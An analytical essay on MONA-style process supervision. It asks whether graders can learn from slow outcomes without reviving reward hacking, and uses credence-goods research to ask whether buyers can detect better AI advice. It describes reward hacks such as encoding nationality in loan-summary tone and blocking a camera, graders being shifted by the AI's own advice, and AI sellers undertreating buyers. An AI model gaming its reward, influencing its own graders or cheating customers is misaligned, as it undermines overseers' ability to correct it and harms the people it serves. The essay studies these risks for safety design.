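A developer could show slow outcomes to the graders without using those outcomes to reward the AI. The graders would mark each plan in advance, as MONA requires, and the AI would train on those marks straight away. Years later, the developer would compare the marks with the results, give more weight to the graders who had forecast well, and teach the others what they had missed.

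Letting graders learn from outcomes could remove much of the disadvantage of not training the AI on them. In the break-even model, a developer whose grader stays at r = 0.2 loses 43% of the possible gain once a competitor has 1,000 outcomes. The developer would lose nothing if the grader learned as much from those outcomes as the competitor's AI did.

Choosing between existing graders takes fewer outcomes than learning from scratch which plans work. Suppose one grader's marks correlate at 0.3 with outcomes and another's at 0.1, and they mark different plans. The better grader will have the higher observed correlation about 74% of the time after 20 results each, and about 98% of the time after 200 each. But if all the graders are poor, choosing between them won't help much, and the developer will have to retrain them.

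Nobody appears to have tried this arrangement with slow outcomes. A few small experiments are relevant to parts of it, but the other arguments for and against it are theoretical.

### From pure foresight to observed results

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the grader arrives at a mark | Advantage | Risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
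| Forecasts whether the step would help her finish the task herself | Among the safest options | The AI gets no credit for plans she couldn't carry out |
| Forecasts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on | Allows plans she can judge but not carry out | She misses good steps whose value she can't see |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Recognises more good steps | The predictor may foresee a high reward from a hack without pointing out the hack |
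| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward she gets | Gives no credit for hacks she would almost never complete | The AI can nudge her into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator | The AI can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out | Otherwise much the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Has the AI finish the task for real | Uses everything the outcome reveals | No safety benefit over ordinary training |

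They expect the second design to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments with language models. They leave it to others to test the whole range in a realistic setting.

Approval is based on a forecast in the first three designs and on observed results in the last three. A grader who has learned from how earlier plans turned out falls somewhere in between, because she uses what she learned to mark each new plan before anyone carries it out.

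### The frozen decision-maker

The fourth design failed in the loan task. When the approval was the score of a decision made by a frozen copy of the model, even the MONA agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. The reward for a summary didn't depend on the agent's own later decision, so the agent had no incentive to coordinate with its future self.

But the strategy worked without collusion from the frozen copy, which only had to respond predictably to tone, accepting after a flattering summary and rejecting after a gloomy one. When Farquhar and colleagues instead had a model rate the summaries without seeing any decision, the agent did not learn this strategy.

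A grader who learns from past outcomes might resist this hack at first, because she grades each summary before she knows whether the decision will score well. But if she later studied thousands of applications with their summaries and results, she might find that gloomy summaries of English applicants had led to higher-scoring decisions. A person who noticed this would probably object, but an AI grader trained only to predict the score would start approving such summaries. This is a prediction, since the experiment did not include a grader that learned.

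### Learned graders in the camera game

Heath's study of the camera game comes closest to testing graders trained on outcomes. Two simple statistical models learned from sampled games to estimate the chance that a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the chance that it would lead to hacking. A move's approval was the first estimate minus the second.

With the best of these graders, the agent did not hack, but it showed the intended behaviour in 11.9% of games, against 99.9% under perfect approval. These results don't measure how much performance is lost by using learned approval. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps and none of the pilots lasted more than 3,072, whereas the original experiment used about a million. Most configurations were also run only once. With longer training, the agent might have closed the gap or started to hack. As Heath points out, an agent that fails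 at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

The learned graders' training data also identified which games had ended in hacking, information that a real developer might lack. Someone who saw only the score would have mistaken a game with a blocked camera for a great success. A more informative experiment would train the graders on scores alone, run for a million steps, and retrain them on the agent's own games during the run.

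### A policy adviser and its graders

Suppose an AI writes memos for a ministry on how to help unemployed people find work. Some memos propose training courses, and others propose wage subsidies, which are payments to employers who hire. In 2027, two graders forecast how many percentage points each scheme will add to participants' employment rate after five years. Grader A expects 2 points from courses and 6 from subsidies, while grader B expects 5 and 3. The AI's reward for each memo is the average of the two forecasts, so the AI's training initially favours proposing subsidies.

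In 2032, the ministry learns that courses added 4 points and subsidies 2. The developer now weights each grader by one divided by her average squared error. Grader A was off by 2 and 4 points, so her average squared error is 10. Grader B was off by 1 point both times, so her average squared error is 1. Grader B therefore gets ten times as much weight, and training switches to favouring courses.

But suppose the AI's subsidy memos had also recommended counting people as employed while the subsidy was still paying their wages. The ministry adopts this rule, so the reported effect of subsidies is 6 points instead of 2, and Grader A looks like the better forecaster.

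| Results used for weighting | Grader A's weight | Reward for a courses memo | Reward for a subsidies memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (2027) | 50% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Accurate results (2032) | 9% | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Inflated results (2032) | 71% | 2.9 | 5.1 |

The AI's advice has changed which grader has more influence over its later training. More data wouldn't correct this, because the counting rule inflates every subsidy result in the same way.

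Under MONA, the AI has no incentive to cause this deliberately. It was rewarded for each memo in 2027, and training never credits those memos with the higher rewards of 2032. The AI might have put the counting rule in its memos only because graders thought it would be cheap to administer. But the incentive would return if the developer marked the 2027 memos again with the new weights and trained on the new marks, because a memo's results would then affect its reward. Developers who retrain their graders should therefore use the retrained graders only on new work.

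### How repeated retraining can bring hacks back

Even with that precaution, repeated retraining can gradually recreate outcome-based training. In the invented coding example, an agent writes a test and then a program. MONA reinforced the thorough test because the grader marked it higher, even though the program earned an average of 1.0 after a weak test and only 0.5 after a thorough one. If the grader learns to predict those rewards, she will give the weak test 1.0 and the thorough one 0.5, and MONA will then reinforce the weak test.

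Farquhar and colleagues prove that when approval is a forecast of an expert's results, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. They describe MONA as one step of improvement over the expert. If the grader then learns to forecast the improved agent's results, the next round of training adds another step. With perfect forecasts and a finite number of situations, repeating this is policy iteration, a standard algorithm that ends at the behaviour with the highest total reward, including any hacks that raise it.

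Learning from outcomes could also teach a grader to approve a Move 37, so what makes the method more competitive also makes it less safe. MONA's only remaining protection is the grader's ability to refuse. A human grader who discovers that weak tests earn high rewards can conclude that the reward is flawed, but an AI grader trained to predict the reward can't be relied on to do that.

Some experimental evidence suggests that selection by results can undo short-sighted training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had a program repeatedly predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best prediction was zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one removed the random variation in the other on the next round, making it easier to predict. Under ordinary training, the program didn't exploit this. The researchers then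 trained several copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With this selection, the programs often learned to make a bad prediction now to get a better score later.

The same selection method had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where it produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. A developer who kept whichever version of an AI adviser had the most successful clients would be selecting in much the same way. The experiments are less direct evidence about reweighting graders, because that selects among graders rather than among versions of the AI.

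### Would delay, held-out cases or old cases help?

A long delay slows this process but doesn't stop it. In the idealised version, each retraining extends a hack backwards by one step. A hack with four necessary steps would take about three retrainings to emerge, or 15 years if the results for each retraining take five years to arrive. The developer would have replaced the AI many times by then, but each new AI would learn from graders shaped by its predecessors' results.

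The developer could instead score graders only on plans that the AI didn't write. Krueger and colleagues tried something similar by rotating programs through separate copies of an environment, so that no program could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the simulated recommender. The method depends on the copies not affecting each other, but real policies often affect each other. If the whole government adopted the AI's counting rule, for example, the results of subsidy schemes designed by people would be inflated too. Graders who had learned only from human plans might also be worse at judging the AI's plans, because training has adapted those plans to please graders.

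Using only cases from before the AI existed is the most secure option, because the AI can't have influenced them. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyze agents that learn what to aim for while they are already acting. In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and would find it easier to succeed as a banker. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother. If the parents agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" when everything it learns is of this second kind.

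An agent can influence what earns it a reward even if its effect is zero on average. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the reward for the other side's win instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the rewarded side, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose. So a developer who found that an AI's advice left the graders' weights unchanged on average couldn't conclude that the AI had no influence over them.

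Old records meet the stricter condition as long as the AI can't alter them or choose which ones the graders study. An AI grader trained on them would resemble the models that learned to predict research outcomes from published papers. But the records may be few and out of date, and the graders would learn nothing from the results of the AI's own plans, including plans that no person had tried before.

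Graders can also learn bad habits from old records. If past ministries made their schemes look successful by counting generously, graders trained on the reported figures will learn to approve generous counting. The AI will then propose it, although it had no influence over the records. Checking a sample of results independently, for instance against tax data, would help. The developer could also compare the retrained graders' marks with the old marks on the same memos. In the ministry example, this would show the reward for subsidies rising from 4.5 to 5.1 and the reward for courses falling, and someone could investigate why before the AI trained on the new marks.

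## Would buyers notice that an outcome-trained AI gives better advice?

"Competitive" can mean that an AI's advice leads to better outcomes, or that the AI wins customers. An AI that gives better advice may not win more customers if they can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI trained on outcomes gives better strategic advice than one trained with MONA. If customers can't see the difference, they have no reason to pay more for the outcome-trained AI, and its developer may earn little from years of collecting outcomes.

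Better advice still helps the clients who follow it, even if they never notice, and they might slowly outgrow their rivals. But the effect on any one client can be tiny. In the break-even model, a developer that ignored 1,000 outcomes lost 43% of the possible gain. If half of all typical plans succeed and each AI picks the best of ten drafts, that loss lowers the success rate from about 57% to about 54%. Over 20 major decisions, a firm with the better adviser would average about 0.6 more successes.

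### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces the classification to Phillip Nelson (1970). A buyer can inspect a search good, such as clothing, before paying for it. She learns the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. After a repair, for example, a car owner knows that her car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

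Strategic advice is usually a credence good. The client eventually learns whether profits rose, but not what they would have been with different advice.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, model what sellers do with this advantage. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. The seller can tell which problem it is, and can cheat in three ways:

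- **Undertreatment:** giving the cheap treatment for a major problem.
- **Overtreatment:** giving the expensive treatment for a minor problem.
- **Overcharging:** giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

The laboratory version of the model shows how cheating can destroy a market. Each problem is equally likely, a cure is worth 10 to the customer, and the treatments cost the seller 2 and 6. Anyone who doesn't trade gets 1.6. With no rules, a selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The customer then has a 50% chance of a cure, worth 5 on average, so she will pay at most 3.4. The seller needs at least 3.6 to do as well as he would by not trading. They can't agree on a price, although honest trade would have left both better off.

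Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider two remedies. Under liability, the seller must fix the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they got, which rules out overcharging. Verifiability also makes sellers honest in theory if they earn the same margin on both treatments. At prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. At 4 and 7, the seller earns 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so she always gives the cheap one, and customers who understand this will avoid her.

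### What happened when people played the game

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play this game for 16 rounds under different rules. They measured efficiency as the share of possible gains from trade that the players achieved, where 0 means the players did no better than if nobody had traded.

| Rules | Customer gets one anonymous seller | Customer chooses among sellers she can recognise |
|---|---|---|
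| None | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Verifiability | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Liability | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability alone worked much worse. Sellers rarely set prices with equal margins, and most set prices that made undertreatment more profitable.

With no rules and one anonymous seller, customers with a major problem were undertreated (given the cheap treatment) 53% of the time. Customers earned 1.0 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by not trading. Competition between anonymous sellers lowered prices and raised the share of customers who traded from 45% to 73%, but it also raised undertreatment to 73%. When customers could also recognise sellers, undertreatment fell only to 64%. Even with no rules and one anonymous seller per customer, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round.

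These customers could judge sellers much more easily than a company can judge a strategic adviser. They learned the result of each treatment immediately, and because the expensive treatment always worked, they knew after a failure that the seller had cheated. When a corporate strategy fails, the company can infer very little about its adviser.

The comparison is limited, though, because Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave out differences in sellers' ability, and their sellers always know what the customer needs. An AI trained on graders' judgments might give worse advice without intending to cheat. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020) is somewhat closer to this case because its sellers can't be sure of their diagnoses. In both its theory and its laboratory experiment, this uncertainty made customers less likely to get the right service and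 reduced trade. None of these experiments directly tests whether buyers can spot the more skilful of two honest advisers.

### Taxis, computers and operations

Field experiments suggest that real sellers also exploit what buyers don't know. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (2013), researchers took taxi rides in Athens while posing as different kinds of passenger. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the route. They were also about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill when passengers seemed not to know the local tariffs.

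Sellers may also charge more when the person choosing the service isn't the one paying. Computer repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Managers who hire a strategy adviser likewise spend their company's money.

Information doesn't always protect buyers. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested whether customers with a broken computer gain from looking up the fault or reading reviews of repair shops. In an earlier version of the study, a correct self-diagnosis didn't lower the price, and a wrong one more than doubled it. Reviews were more useful, but only if they were reliable. Shops with good ratings in the reviews that Yelp recommended tended to charge less, while those with good ratings in its other reviews tended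 to charge more.

Expert buyers seem to do better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's family member. That is consistent with surgeons overtreating patients who can't judge their advice, although physicians and their families may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

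### When the seller is an AI

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran a one-round version of the game with human buyers and AI sellers. The AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was told to earn as much as possible for the human it represented. With no rules, 44% to 50% of buyers chose to deal with an AI seller, compared with 66% for human sellers. Under liability, the figure was 77% or 78% for both kinds of seller.

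So buyers trusted AI sellers less, but they were bad at adjusting to how a particular AI behaved. One version of the AI had only the instructions, while another also saw data on how 300 earlier buyers had chosen among human sellers. With no rules, the second version set its higher price at 7 instead of 5 and gave the same cheap treatment. About as many people bought from it as from the first, but four buyers' combined earnings fell from 3.6 to −0.3, while the sellers' rose from 5.2 to 9.3.

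Disclosure helped much more. In another experiment, human sellers could let the AI act for them and choose its goal. When buyers couldn't see the goal and there were no rules, 53% chose an AI that maximised only the seller's earnings, probably because its prices were lower. Only 20% chose one that maximised the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goals, 11% chose the first kind and 58% the second, and efficiency rose from 0.52 to 0.74. But sellers earned the most when every AI maximised only its seller's earnings and buyers didn't know it, so sellers might not disclose such goals voluntarily.

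An AI company could similarly disclose how it trained its adviser, but it's unclear which training method buyers would prefer. Erlei's buyers could easily see why an AI that values their earnings is better for them. With training methods, "trained on real business results" may sound better to a client than "trained on expert judgments", even if the results were few and misleading. Erlei's buyers could also rely on what the experimenters told them, whereas a client would need an auditor to confirm a company's description of its training.

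Using an AI to choose the adviser may not help either. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, played both buyers and sellers. Over 16 rounds with no rules, the buyers learned to trade once prices were low enough, without considering whether those prices gave sellers a reason to cheat. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings nearly always planned to provide less than the buyer needed. Buyers did worse when they could recognise these sellers. Four buyers together earned $55, compared with $160 when sellers were anonymous and $102 if they had stayed out of the market. When sellers had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. These results give little reason to assume that newer models will be better buyers, though they may be.

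### How many cases it takes to see a difference

Even a careful buyer comparing two honest advisers needs a lot of data to tell which one is better. Suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between their success rates, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of cases she needs from each adviser.

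| Success rates | Cases needed per adviser |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| about 54% and 57% (the break-even example) | 4,500 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 |

A company that made 50 comparable decisions a year with each adviser would need 31 years to tell a 55% success rate from a 50% one, plus the time until the last results arrived. Recording how much profit each plan made, instead of whether it succeeded, reduces the number of cases needed, but only from about 4,500 to about 2,900 in the break-even example.

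A client doesn't need statistical proof to change advisers and may reasonably choose whichever has done better so far, but choosing this way is only slightly better than guessing. After 20 cases each, an adviser with a 55% success rate would be ahead of one with a 50% rate about 56% of the time, behind 32% of the time and level otherwise.

Fund managers are easier to compare because their returns are public, frequent and measured in money. Analysts often judge them by the information ratio, which is a manager's average yearly return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A manager who beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5. The t-statistic, which measures how clearly a record stands out from luck, equals the ratio times the square root of the number of years. This manager would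 need (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, a common threshold.

Few clients wait that long. If yearly excess returns are independent and normally distributed, this skilled manager has a 19% chance of trailing the benchmark over three years, while a manager with no skill has a 50% chance of beating it. If one manager in ten is this skilled and the rest have no skill, only about 15% of the managers ahead after three years are skilled.

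### Do professional clients reward skill?

Pension funds and other large institutions have expert staff and often pay consultants to help them choose fund managers. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* covers 3,400 such institutions between 1994 and 2003. The institutions tended to hire managers who had recently earned high excess returns, but those excess returns didn't continue. They would have done about as well if they had kept the managers they fired.

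Personal connections also affect which managers get hired. *Choosing Investment Managers*, by Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020), examined how institutions chose managers for $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. Managers who already knew someone at the institution or at its consultant were more likely to be chosen. In the published version, Goyal and colleagues report that connections had about as much influence as past performance but didn't lead to higher returns afterwards. Consultants may not correct such mistakes. The investment writer Larry Swedroe describes a study by Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez that found no evidence that consultants' recommendations add value.

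These studies show that well-resourced professionals will pay for managers who are familiar or have recently been lucky, even when the outcome is a number that anyone can check. They don't prove that clients overlook real skill, since few managers may have lasting skill, and a good one may become less successful after attracting too much money. Buyers of strategic advice have less data, so they are unlikely to choose better.

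### Why blind buyers help and hurt process-based supervision

If clients can't tell whose advice is better, a developer using MONA loses few sales by ignoring outcomes. Its AI might even sell better. Forecasters rewarded for good process were less accurate than those rewarded for accuracy, but more persuasive. An AI trained to satisfy careful judges may similarly produce plans that impress clients, since clients judge the plans too.

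But buyers' inability to judge advice also helps sellers of bad advice. A competitor can train an AI to win customers by using client ratings or contract renewals, which are plentiful and arrive within weeks or months, even if the strategies take five years to show results. Suppose a client is excited about a merger that will probably fail. A careful grader would reward the AI for advising against it, whereas training on client ratings might reward the AI for praising it. The AI trained on ratings could have happier clients for years. This is outcome-based training on a quick proxy, and it gives the AI an incentive to manage its clients' impressions over many steps.

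A developer also has little reason to pay for good graders if buyers can't judge the quality of the advice. Suppose an adviser charges $100,000 per plan, and long expert audits during training would raise the success rate from 50% to 55%. If clients can't see the improvement, the audits bring in no extra revenue. A rival that uses a quick AI grader can charge less and seem just as good.

A form of liability could change this. If the adviser charged $200,000 for each plan that succeeded and nothing for the rest, the same improvement would be worth $10,000 per plan, and better grading would pay for itself if it cost no more than that. However, Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability is hard to impose because the result must be verifiable. The adviser and client could disagree about what counts as success for a five-year strategy and whether the client carried it out properly.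 The developer would also have a strong reason to train its AI on whatever determines the payment, which would bring back the incentives that MONA removes.

Verifiability is easier to arrange. A client could ask for records of who graded the AI's plans and how long they spent, much as a car owner asks a mechanic for the replaced parts. The records would expose a developer that had paid for less grading than it advertised, but they wouldn't show whether the graders were good at predicting outcomes.

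### Buyers who can tell

Some buyers have enough comparable decisions to measure an adviser's quality themselves. An insurer that handles 100,000 claims a year could send 1,560 to each of two AI systems in under two weeks, then compare the results once the claims are settled. Retail chains could do the same with prices, and banks with small loans. The pension funds' record suggests that a buyer needs more than size. It also needs many similar decisions, a reliable measure of success and the discipline to assign cases at random.

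Traders can detect small advantages if they trade often. A firm that makes 1,000 independent trades a day with each of two AI systems could tell a 51% success rate from 50% in about 39 trading days. An investor who makes a few large bets a year has too few results to detect a difference that small.

Militaries can compare systems in exercises and simulations, where 390 engagements with each system would be enough to tell a 60% success rate from 50%. These tests could show which system gives better tactical advice, provided they resemble real combat. Wars are too rare to show much about which gives better advice on grand strategy. But a country with worse advice may lose a war even if its generals could not have known that the advice was worse.

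AI companies that use their own systems can compare them unusually well. They can give two versions of an AI the same engineering task, measure how fast the resulting program runs, and repeat this thousands of times. They also control the training, so they can act on a difference as soon as they find it. The difficulty of telling which AI is better therefore does little to protect process-based supervision in fast internal work. But when a company asks its AI which line of research to pursue for the next five years, it will have only a few slow results to compare, like any other client.
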